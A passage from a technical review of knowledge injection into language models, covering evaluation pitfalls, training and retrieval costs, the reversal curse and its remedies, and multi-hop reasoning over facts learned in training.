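| Active Reading, SimpleWikiQA | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 90.6% | 71% |
| Active Reading, FinanceBench, all questions | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 57.4% | 41% |

These lower figures compare a small trained model with a much larger model that reads the documents, so they mix the effects of memory and size. They are more useful to someone who could give the documents to a strong model, while the original ratios are better for judging how much of a document a model has absorbed. At equal size, the 70B model that Lin and colleagues trained with Active Reading scored 77.1% on SimpleWikiQA, 13 points below the 70B model that read the pages, although the model that read the pages had the advantage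 of instruction tuning.

The SQuAD result is more convincing because the reader was not weak and SPA's score was within one question of the reader's. But the passages are short and heavily rewritten.

Retrieval scores also depend on settings. Ovadia and colleagues retrieved between one and five chunks and saw that the number could change accuracy by several points, but found no rule for predicting the best one. A poorly tuned search system lowers o and makes training look better than it is.

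### Guessing and earlier knowledge

Random guessing gives 25% on QuALITY. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, its score is

$$s = 0.25 + 0.75k$$

By this formula, Llama 3 8B could answer 19% of the questions without guessing before training, 42% after training on EntiGraph text, and 47% with retrieval. These shares are much lower than the raw scores. R stays at 80%, because the subtractions remove the 0.25 and the division cancels the 0.75. The formula works only if the model guesses equally well in all three cases. But training could help it rule out wrong options, which would raise its score on questions where it still has to guess.

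Models' prior knowledge makes test scores harder to interpret. Models already score 61% to 73% on MultiHop-RAG before training on the documents, so a trained model's 88% mostly reflects answers it could already give or guess. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions and rewritten text from two document collections, and Qwen3-4B answered 70.6% of the test questions on one collection correctly before this training. Retrieval tests have the same weakness. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) reports that retrieval brought no significant improvement on several benchmarks, even when it returned the right paragraphs, and suggests that the models often knew the answers already.

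The recovery ratio is unreliable when having the document adds little to the model's score. Suppose a model scores 70% before training, 73% after training and 74% with the document. The ratio is then 75%, but one more point after training would raise it to 100%. Invented documents, such as the patient records in LongHealth, mostly avoid this problem.

### Questions that resemble the training text

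A generator that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens about a short passage will probably cover most of what could be on a test. The training text and the test can overlap closely when a language model that has read the same documents also writes the test questions. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) had a model extract claims from 15 documents and write ten questions about each claim, eight for training and two for testing. The test therefore measures whether the trained model can answer reworded versions of questions it was trained on. That is useful if users ask about the same claims, but it doesn't show how the model handles questions about something the generator left out, which a reader with the document could still look up.

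Overlap between the synthetic data and the tested answers can't explain Active Reading's lead over synthetic QA on SimpleWikiQA, since synthetic QA covered slightly more of those answers. People wrote the SQuAD and QuALITY questions years before these generators existed. A stricter test would be to delete every synthetic passage that answers a particular test question, train on the rest, and check whether the model can still answer it.

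### Who decides whether an answer is right?

Free-text answers need a scoring rule or a judge. Soudani and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. They point out that this rule rejects "Nathanson" when the reference is "Jeff Nathanson", and accepts a reply that lists several names if one of them is right.

Model judges are more flexible but don't always agree. Kou and colleagues had two models score each answer and called in a third when they differed. Across 242,255 answers, the first two gave exactly the same score 70.7% of the time. When the researchers reduced the scores to right or wrong, agreement was 84.8%. Some of that would happen by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

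$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.69, which implies that chance alone would give about 51%. If both judges make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 8% of the time.

Random mistakes of this kind shrink the differences between methods but leave R unchanged, for the same reason that guessing does. A scoring preference for one style of answer is more harmful because it can distort R. In Figuerola Hurtado's experiment, a model with a low-rank adapter scored 84.2% closed-book on questions about the trained claims. The untrained model scored about zero closed-book, 58.9% with a keyword search, and 65.6% with the right chunk in its prompt, so R is 128%. But the scoring program compares wording, and the adapter had learned to give answers of one to six words, like the reference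 answers, while the untrained model tended to paraphrase. Figuerola Hurtado acknowledges that this favours the adapter and treats the retrieval score as a lower bound.

*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports that closed-book models matched or beat retrieval on science questions. However, retrieval supplied four solved training questions instead of source documents, so the result is weak evidence of how training compares with reading the text.

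### What each approach costs

Putting whole documents in the prompt needs no preparation, but it makes every question expensive. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) measured an average cost of about $0.118 per question for prompts of 248,000 tokens, and $0.0045 for retrieval with about 8,400 tokens. The retrieval figure excludes some of the cost of running the search.

Training reverses the pattern. It costs a lot at the start, and afterwards each prompt contains only the question. Dividing the earlier estimates for generating the EntiGraph corpus, about $37,000 with GPT-4 Turbo and $700 with gpt-oss-120b, by the cost per question gives a rough break-even point:

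| Alternative | Questions needed to recover $700 | Questions needed to recover $37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole documents in the prompt | 6,000 | 310,000 |
| Retrieval | 160,000 | 8.2 million |

The true numbers are higher, because this leaves out the computation for training and assumes that a closed-book question costs nothing. The prices also come from different models and documents. But the order of magnitude suggests that saving money is a weak reason to replace retrieval unless a system answers very many questions. Speed may be a better reason, since Figuerola Hurtado's retrieval system typically took 2.9 seconds to answer, compared with an estimated 0.3 to 0.8 seconds for the adapter.

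### When the documents change

Retrieval's main advantage here is that only the index needs updating when documents change. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a support system built on retrieval because its help articles and product pages change constantly. Each refresh points the search to the latest snapshot of the collection, and every retrieved document comes with its source so that staff can check an answer.

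Retrieval can still return outdated text if the old version stays in the index. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that when a policy changes a deadline from 30 days to 60, the two versions are almost equally similar to a question about the deadline. It cites a version-tracking system that answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval.

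Updating the weights takes more work, because the operator has to generate new text about the changed document and train again. At the prices above, the new text would cost about $3 to $140 for an article as long as those in QuALITY. The training is the larger problem. Starting again from the original model means repeating the run on the whole synthetic corpus. Training only on the new text is quicker, but it has no step that deletes the old deadline, and the model may still give that deadline in response to some wordings of the question. Tang and colleagues list rapidly changing knowledge among the cases they have not tested.

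An operator could keep stable background knowledge in the weights and use retrieval for whatever changes. The model would then sometimes have an old fact in its weights and a new one in its prompt. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that adding passages only as parameters worked less well than supplying them as text for precise facts about particular entities. When passages contradicted what the model had learned in pretraining, it followed them most reliably if it received them both as text and as added parameters. That is somewhat encouraging, but the added parameters and the text agreed in that test. After a policy change they would disagree, and a separate test would be needed to measure how often the model gives the old answer.

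## Why can a model that learned "A is B" fail to answer who B is?

A model can say both what Hedda Quill founded and who founded Tarnholm Optics when the invented document is in its prompt. If it is instead trained on the sentence "Hedda Quill founded Tarnholm Optics", it may answer the first question but fail the second, a failure called the reversal curse. Paraphrases that keep the founder before the company don't help. The remedies that work train the model to produce the founder's name, usually by putting the company first in the training text.

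### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, had GPT-4 invent people, each with a name and a description, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 of these people, the training text always gave the name first, and for another 30 it always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. For a third group of 30 people, the training text used both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be stated either way.

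They fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on all three groups and tested it with new wordings on the first two.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The score of 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. For the reverse questions, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. In 12 runs with four sizes of GPT-3, the difference was never statistically significant, and the random name was slightly more probable in 11 of them.

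More paraphrases in the same order made no difference. The smallest model still scored zero on reverse questions after training on 100 facts per group with 100 paraphrases each. But when the statement was in the prompt, even this model reversed it correctly at least 96% of the time, so it failed only when it had to recall the fact from its weights.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it gave the celebrity's name only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to withhold information about private people.

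### What the training loss leaves out

If we treat each name as one token, the loss on the sentence about Hedda Quill is

$$L = -\log p(\text{Hedda Quill}) - \log p(\text{founded} \mid \text{Hedda Quill}) - \log p(\text{Tarnholm Optics} \mid \text{Hedda Quill founded})$$

The last term trains the model to predict the company's name after seeing the founder's, but no term trains it to do the reverse. The model does predict the founder's name in the first term, but with no earlier text to base the prediction on.

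In principle, the forward probabilities are enough to work out the answer. With A for the founder and B for the company, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}$$

To use this, however, a program would have to try every possible founder and compare how strongly each one predicts Tarnholm Optics. A language model asked "Who founded Tarnholm Optics?" instead estimates the next token directly, and training on the original sentence did not improve that estimate.

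*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing in the weights of a simplified one-layer model. Let Y(B, A) be the weight that measures how strongly A in the input supports B as the output. Training on "A B" raises Y(B, A), but the reverse question depends on a different weight, Y(A, B), which this training doesn't change. If both weights start at zero, training moves the probability of B after A toward 1, while the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the vocabulary size.

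Real models have many layers, and this may not be the whole explanation. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suspect that language models also fail to represent a concept consistently and to keep it separate from other concepts. They report a different model design that avoids the curse without training on reversed text. It may help future models, but it doesn't help someone training an existing one.

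### Turning the text around

One repair is to train on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to do this. Token reversal and word reversal reverse the order of all the tokens or words. Entity-preserving reversal reverses the words but keeps each name intact. Random segment reversal cuts the text at random places, reverses the order of the pieces and marks the joins with a special token.

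They first tested these methods on invented pairs of code names. They trained the model on every pair in the forward direction and half of the pairs in reverse, then tested it on the other half in reverse. The table shows each method applied to the sentence about Hedda Quill, with a slash for the special token, and the method's accuracy on the code names. Each word was a single token in this test.

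| Method | Training text | Two-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | Hedda Quill founded Tarnholm Optics. | 0% | 0% |
| Word reversal | . Optics Tarnholm founded Quill Hedda | 95.8% | 2.0% |
| Entity-preserving | . Tarnholm Optics founded Hedda Quill | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments of up to five words | Optics. / founded Tarnholm / Hedda Quill | 100% | 100% |

Word reversal trains the model to produce "Quill Hedda", and the model apparently can't put longer names back in the right order. The pieces of text that reversal keeps intact have to be at least as long as the answer. On the invented celebrities, Llama 2 7B trained with entity-preserving reversal could produce 89.7% of the names from the descriptions but only 6.0% of the descriptions from the names, because the method still scrambles descriptions. When reversal kept random segments of up to 25 tokens intact,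 the model produced 99.0% of the names and 70.0% of the descriptions.

The method is also limited when a question gives only one clue. Golovneva and colleagues reversed the biographies of the 100,000 invented people. After entity-preserving reversal, the model named 99.0% of the people when given all six facts about each, but none when given only a birth date. Some of the people share a birth date, but that can't explain a score of zero. In a reversed biography, the name comes after all the other facts, so the model ties it to the whole set. To answer a question like "Who was born on October 2, 1996?", the model therefore needs a training sentence that goes from that date alone to the name.

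Training on reversed text seems to do little harm to a model's general performance. Models with 1.4 billion weights, pretrained on a trillion tokens, averaged 47.5% on standard tests without reversal and 48.8% with random segment reversal. A model trained on twice as much ordinary text scored 49.4%. But the gain on real facts was small. With the best method, accuracy at naming a celebrity when given their parent's name rose from about 1% to 3.6%.

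### Hiding the name that the model must produce

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, found a way to give this practice without reversing the text. They put a copy of the document with randomly chosen tokens hidden in the prompt, and train the model to write out the original. For example, the model might read "□ founded Tarnholm Optics" and then have to produce "Hedda Quill founded Tarnholm Optics". The loss is

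$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \tilde{x}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where x̃ is the whole damaged copy. In the masking method that Pulivarthi and colleagues tested at IBM, the model sees only the damaged text before the token that it predicts. Here it also sees what comes afterwards, so it can use the company's name as a clue to the founder's.

Pan and colleagues tested this on invented celebrities, 100 invented biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. The table gives the scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on questions that reverse the order of the text. Each score is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

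| Training text | Celebrities | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.2% | 28.2% |
| With paraphrases in the same order | 0.4% | 0.1% | 39.6% |
| With entity-preserving reversal | 12.5% | 1.1% | 42.5% |
| With paraphrases in a new order | – | – | 62.8% |
| Masked fine-tuning | 94.9% | 59.8% | 93.0% |

The Wikipedia column is the best evidence about ordinary rewriting. Both sets had ten paraphrases per article, but changing the order of the information raised the score by 23 points more than changing only the wording. The three other models in the study also did much better when the order changed.

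Masked fine-tuning did even better and needs no generator, though each training example contains the text twice. But Pan and colleagues compared it with only ten paraphrases per article, far fewer than EntiGraph or SPA would produce. They also report each model's best score at any point during training, and a user without test questions couldn't tell when the model had reached it.

The low scores for reversed text are hard to reconcile with the earlier result on celebrities, where entity-preserving reversal led to a score of 89.7%. The two studies used different models and scoring, and perhaps different numbers of paraphrases. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

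### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion models train on this kind of task from the start. Training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. In an early sign that such training would help, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on a celebrity test where Llama scored zero.

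Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned several models on facts in one direction only. On T-REx, a set of facts with varied relations, the diffusion model LLaDA 8B scored 92.3% in the trained direction and 81.5% in reverse. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.3% and 2.8% in reverse, and the newer Qwen3.5 4B scored 100% and 0%. Answers could be at most 32 tokens long, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning before answering would help.

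Hiding the first name in "A is B" trains the model to find A when the blank comes before B. The reverse question has the blank after B, and Jeon and colleagues point out that success there needs a further explanation. In their one-layer model, the support that B gives to A as the missing token is

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y(A, B)$$

where i is the position of the blank and j the position of B. The attention weight α determines how much the model uses the token at position j, and depends on the two positions. Y(A, B) doesn't depend on them, as long as the model encodes only relative positions, and only in its attention. Training on "□ is B" therefore also strengthens the answer to "B is □".

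They tested this by changing only how a one-layer model encodes positions. On sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with absolute positions, 43.1% with RoPE, a common relative method, and 99.8% with ALiBi, a simpler relative method. All three versions scored at least 98% in the trained direction. These results support the explanation for small models, but they found only indirect signs of the same mechanism in LLaDA.

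Diffusion models also show the reversal curse. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B". It correctly answered 92.0% of questions like "Who is A's parent?" but only 46.7% of questions like "Who is B's child?" Some of the drop comes from wording, because accuracy also fell to 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which still asks for the parent. A low score on a reverse question can therefore mean that the model lacks practice with the question's wording as well as its direction.

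### One fact or two?

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little sign that models store a fact as a single connection, usable in both directions, even when training enables them to answer the reverse question. They compared ordinary next-token training, masked fine-tuning, and masked language modelling, in which a model like BERT fills in hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

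The experiments used four sets of facts, three of them from Lampinen and colleagues' work on inferences that models fail to draw from training text. Many facts appeared in both directions in training, and the models were tested on the reverse of facts that appeared in only one direction. The simplest set had 20,000 facts written as three symbols each, such as "A > B". Training included 19,800 of them in both directions, which gave the models plenty of evidence that "B < A" always goes with "A > B".

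Ordinary training still gave reverse accuracy near zero on every set. The table shows the results of the two other methods on three of the sets, and the results when the researchers never hid the source, the entity that comes first in the training sentence.

| Facts | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
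| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative. Those models read damaged text in which both entities were still visible, but they were never trained to predict the source from the rest of the sentence. Seeing a name in training isn't enough for a model to learn to supply it, even in the forward direction. When the researchers hid everything except the second entity, a model trained by masked language modelling scored zero at supplying that entity, although the entity had been visible at every training step.

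A model must practise producing the source, but that isn't always enough. On the three-symbol facts, masked language modelling worked reliably only if training hid both the source and the second entity. On the other sets, the comparison between the two methods is uneven because one used BERT-Large, with 340 million weights, and the other used Gemma 3 4B.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal states as it answered forward and reverse questions about the same 20 facts. The two states were far apart, though they should have been close together if the model had stored each fact once. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to recognise the difference between the two states, to test whether a fixed step leads from any fact to its reverse. When the model had been trained with masked fine-tuning, the classifier couldn't tell the step to the reverse fact from the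 step to an unrelated fact. When the model had been trained with masked language modelling, the classifier mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source.

These results suggest that the model stores the two directions as separate entries. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a nonlinear link between them might still exist. But the results are consistent with the one-layer analysis, where Y(B, A) and Y(A, B) are separate weights. Diffusion models reuse Y(A, B) for blanks on either side of B, but they too have to learn it separately from Y(B, A).

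### A bridge instead of a reversed sentence

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got part of the way without showing the model the reverse fact. They matched 100 invented couples and trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on three kinds of question for each:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Bob", repeated six times
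- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice"
- "The name of Bob is?" with the answer "Bob"

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?" Accuracy rose from about zero, after training on the forward facts alone, to nearly 50%. The second and third questions add no information about who married whom, but they make the model more likely to treat "Alice's husband" and "Bob" alike, so that what it learns about the wife of one carries over to the other.

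Ma and colleagues prove that a similar method works in a one-layer model, because gradient descent prefers solutions with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. A simplified case with one couple shows the idea. Let the columns stand for Alice and Bob as input and the rows for Alice and Bob as output, with c for the missing link from Bob to Alice:

$$\text{forward fact only: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{with identity statements: } \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

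For c between 0 and 1, the first matrix has a nuclear norm of 1 + c, which is smallest when c is 0, so the model learns no reverse link. The second has a norm of √(4 + (1 − c)²), which falls from 2.24 at c = 0 to 2 at c = 1, so the preferred solution includes the reverse link.

The method is fragile in a real language model. When the plain statement "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the question about Alice's husband, the model never learned the reverse. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but about 10% when they were three tokens long, and most real names of people and companies are at least that long. Early in training, the model also learned the shortcut of answering "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob".

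The result shows that a model can sometimes infer the reverse without reading it. But Alice's name still appears as an answer in the training data, as expected from the experiments with hidden names. Each couple also needs its own bridging question. If you already have a generator, having it write "Bob's wife is Alice" is simpler and probably more reliable.

### Each fact needs its own reverse

Rewriting therefore helps with reverse questions mainly by stating facts in the reverse order. The hard paraphrase of the invented document did this for the fact about the founder but not for the one about the town. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) also notes that paraphrasing alone can't remove the reversal curse unless it reverses at least part of the sentence.

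Practice in reversing some facts doesn't carry over to others, unlike the practice with request forms in the experiments with capitals. Showing a model 99% of the three-symbol facts in both directions barely helped it reverse the remaining 1%. The result was similar when He and colleagues tried to repair LLaDA by hiding whole names at once and adding reversed statements for 200 of 1,513 parent-child pairs, along with exercises in naming the inverse relation. Accuracy on "Who is B's child?" rose by only three points.

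A generator can cover both directions by going through a list of atomic facts and, for each entity in a fact, writing at least one question whose answer is that entity. EntiGraph and Knowledge-Instruct do something similar when they write about each entity in turn, which may explain part of their lead over paraphrases. The usual test scores combine questions in both directions, so they don't measure how much this contributes.

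A fact that links two entities has to be written in two directions instead of one, which adds a modest amount of text. The amount grows when several clues could lead to the same answer. To identify Tarnholm Optics from its town, its product or its founder, the model needs text that leads from each of these clues to the company's name.

### When the reverse is false

"B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Coda-Forno and colleagues' tests include the nonsense sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon". Swapping the nouns makes it false, and the correct reverse is "glon are less dangerous than femp". Jeon and colleagues generalize this: reversing a relation R between A and B requires replacing R with its inverse as well as swapping the names.

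Mechanical reversal can make a true sentence read almost like an ordinary false one. Entity-preserving reversal turns "Hedda Quill founded Tarnholm Optics." into ". Tarnholm Optics founded Hedda Quill". Golovneva and colleagues argue that a model can tell reversed text from normal text by its syntax, and in their biography tests the reversed text didn't damage forward recall. But a short sentence has few syntactic signs that it has been reversed. Asking the trained model whether Tarnholm Optics founded Hedda Quill would directly test whether it learned the reversed sentence as a fact.

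Coda-Forno and colleagues ran a similar check on their masked methods. They prompted the trained models with "glon are more dangerous than" to see whether the models would complete it with "femp", which would make the sentence false. The models never did, so they had learned more than an association between the two words.

A generator that has the document in its prompt can choose the right inverse, but it can still claim too much. If Tarnholm Optics has its headquarters in Velmouth, the generator can safely write "Tarnholm Optics is a company based in Velmouth", but "the company based in Velmouth is Tarnholm Optics" implies that it is the only one there. The same problem affects the identity bridge. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is normally true, but "the child of Alice's mother is Alice" is misleading if Alice has a brother.

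## Can the model combine injected facts and draw conclusions from them?

Many useful questions require the model to combine two facts, or to take a further step after recalling one. Suppose one document names Hedda Quill's company and another names the town where the company has its headquarters. A model trained on both can usually answer a question about either document, but it often fails if it has to say immediately which town Quill's company is based in. It does much better if it first writes out the company's name, or if its training text already combines the two facts.

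### One step beyond recall

Allen-Zhu and Li studied the simplest case in *Part 3.2, Knowledge Manipulation*, their second paper on invented people. Their model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person and could recall nearly every birth date and field of study. They gave each of the 100 fields an arbitrary "luckiness" rank, then fine-tuned the model on questions about 50,000 of the people. Each question required one step beyond recall. In one version, half of the training answers began with the relevant facts, as in "October; September. No." The table shows accuracy on the other 50,000 people.

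| Question | Guessing | Answering directly | Writing out the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was A born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is A's field luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model could compare two fields almost perfectly once it had named them, but did little better than guessing when it had to answer immediately. Even after practice in writing out the facts, it scored only 55.0% when it had to say directly which field was luckier. The easiest question, which only required sorting 12 months into odd and even, also took a lot of training. After training on questions about 10,000 people, the model answered it correctly just 75.9% of the time.

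The 2023 version of GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It compared birth dates correctly 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1910. Yet it could tell whether the sum of two small numbers was even without writing down the sum. Since comparing dates is no harder than that, the difficulty seems to come from using facts stored in the weights.

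Accuracy on reverse questions stayed near zero even when the questions listed all six facts about a person and asked only for a first name. When asked for the Bible verse before a given one, GPT-4 got around this problem by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. This works because online copies print the numbers both before and after the verses. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents for the same reason.

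### Two facts from separate documents

A two-hop question requires two facts that share an entity, called the bridge. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on every chain, with its two facts in separate documents and 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 450 of the chains, the training text also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" They tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

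The models recalled the single facts perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out intermediate steps before answering (chain-of-thought). When they had to answer directly, their accuracy was no better than chance. In the two open models, the loss on the right city was about the same as on a random one, so the models assigned both about the same probability.

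The order in which a model stores facts across its layers probably doesn't fully explain why it fails to combine them. A model could fail if it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, because it has already passed that layer by the time it finds the entity that links the two facts. But if the storage order were random, about half of the chains would still work. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed.

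Accuracy did rise above zero when both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document, and when one of the facts was real. In the experiment with real facts, Llama 3 8B learned only facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then answered two-hop questions about that language's creator or release year. It recalled more than 99% of the new facts and correctly answered about 65% of the questions about the real entities. If it had combined the two perfectly, it would have correctly answered about 64% of the two-hop questions, but it answered roughly 20%.

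The first change supports part of the reasoning behind EntiGraph, since a passage about two entities can bring together facts that appear separately in the source. But it doesn't show that the model learned to combine facts. When Russ and Showing appear in the same text, the model can learn to predict one from the other without using the bridge.

### The same gap with biomedical facts

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology found the same problem in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database and trained models on 1,000 at a time, each written as a short question with its answer. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of these questions. In one chain of facts, the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and the drug Mecasermin targets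 that gene. The test question is which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo.

The table gives results for the biomedical facts.

| Model | Single facts | Chained, answered directly | Chained, with chain-of-thought | Chained, after moving an internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 50.4% |

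Larger models gained more from chain-of-thought reasoning but were hardly better at answering directly. Varying the number of facts from 100 to 10,000 made little difference either.

Questions with a shared answer were much easier. After learning which protein carries each of two drugs, six models were asked to name the protein that carries both, and they answered 77% to 98% of such questions correctly when answering directly. But the shared protein was the answer to both training questions, so a model could answer correctly by recalling either fact.

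For the last column, the researchers copied the model's internal representation of the first entity from one layer to another while it processed the question. This added no information, so the model must have had some of the missing facts in a form it wasn't using. The figures are an upper limit, because a question counted as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 28-layer model has 784 pairs. As a control, the researchers inserted the representation from an unrelated question, which gave 15% to 19%, but they tried only one position per layer, so the control had far fewer chances to succeed by luck.

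### Why the second step fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented facts and on two-hop questions about some of them. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had already served as the second step of some training question. They stayed near chance if they had seen the second fact only on its own. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the lower layers can look up a single fact by themselves, so the upper layers learn only to output the result. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and they haven't been trained to do that for facts the model saw only on their own.

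This would explain the results with invented spouses, where the model had never practised using any test question's second fact as a second step. Facts about a real programming language, by contrast, have probably served as second steps many times in pretraining.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, proposes a different cause for cases where the bridge is a familiar entity. Suppose a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model output "Japan" when someone asks for the country. But a question about that country's head of state needs the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" to resemble Japan in the middle layers, and there it still resembles the old country. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss:

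$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d) - e_t(o) \rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o) \rVert^2}$$

Here hₜ(d) is the model's state at layer t after reading the descriptive phrase d, and eₜ(o) is the original model's state at the same layer after reading the entity's name in a neutral sentence. Minimising the term pulls hₜ(d) towards eₜ(o). Another term keeps descriptions of other people unchanged.

On 213 two-hop questions that depended on a changed fact, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71% with LEGIBLE. It scored 54% on the same chains with its original facts. On questions that combined invented people with real entities, LEGIBLE raised Llama 3 8B's score from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity.

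Dai and colleagues also tried changing the loss to pull the entity's representation in a middle layer towards its representation in a later layer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on chained questions from 9.6% to 18.7%. In Shi's test, the same method scored 23%, below ordinary fine-tuning.

LEGIBLE is promising but doesn't yet solve the problem for obscure documents. It needs the model to already represent the bridge entity well, as a model does for Japan but not for Tarnholm Optics. None of Shi's tests has the model combine two facts about entities that are new to it.

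### Writing the conclusions into the training text

Models are much better at combining facts that they can see in the prompt. A generator can therefore draw the conclusions beforehand and add them to the training text. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this at Google DeepMind with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The aim was latent generalization, which means answering from what the training text implies but doesn't state. They used four sets of text:

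| Training text | Test |
|---|---|
| 100 comparisons of nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? |
| 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Choose the right statement about troff and yomp from six |
| Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities | Choose the name that fits a description from four |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 kinds of animals and objects | Rewordings, reversals, syllogisms and held-out categories |

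The fourth set copies the structure of real knowledge but replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, so "dogs are mammals" becomes, for example, "gruds are abmes". The wrong options are hard to rule out because each is true of something else in the articles. For a held-out category, the training text states only its parent category, and the model has to infer everything else.

The researchers compared fine-tuning on the text with putting the same text in the prompt. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt because the model handled longer prompts poorly. For both methods, they measured which option the model gave the highest probability, so it could not reason in writing.

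They then had a language model write additional training text using two prompts. The local prompt covers one sentence at a time, with instructions to rephrase it and state anything that follows from it alone. One of its examples turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". The global prompt contains the whole training set followed by one target document, with instructions to work through that document's consequences given all the other documents and state them as explicitly as possible.

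On the celebrity test, fine-tuning scored near zero, while putting the text in the prompt gave almost perfect accuracy. Fine-tuning on the augmented text did about as well as prompting. On the nonsense comparisons, prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning, perhaps because the words were confusing. Prompting accuracy also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

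Fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on syllogisms. This may reflect word association, since "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" make "All X include Z" a likely sentence even without logical inference. Putting the text in the prompt worked much better, and augmented fine-tuning worked best.

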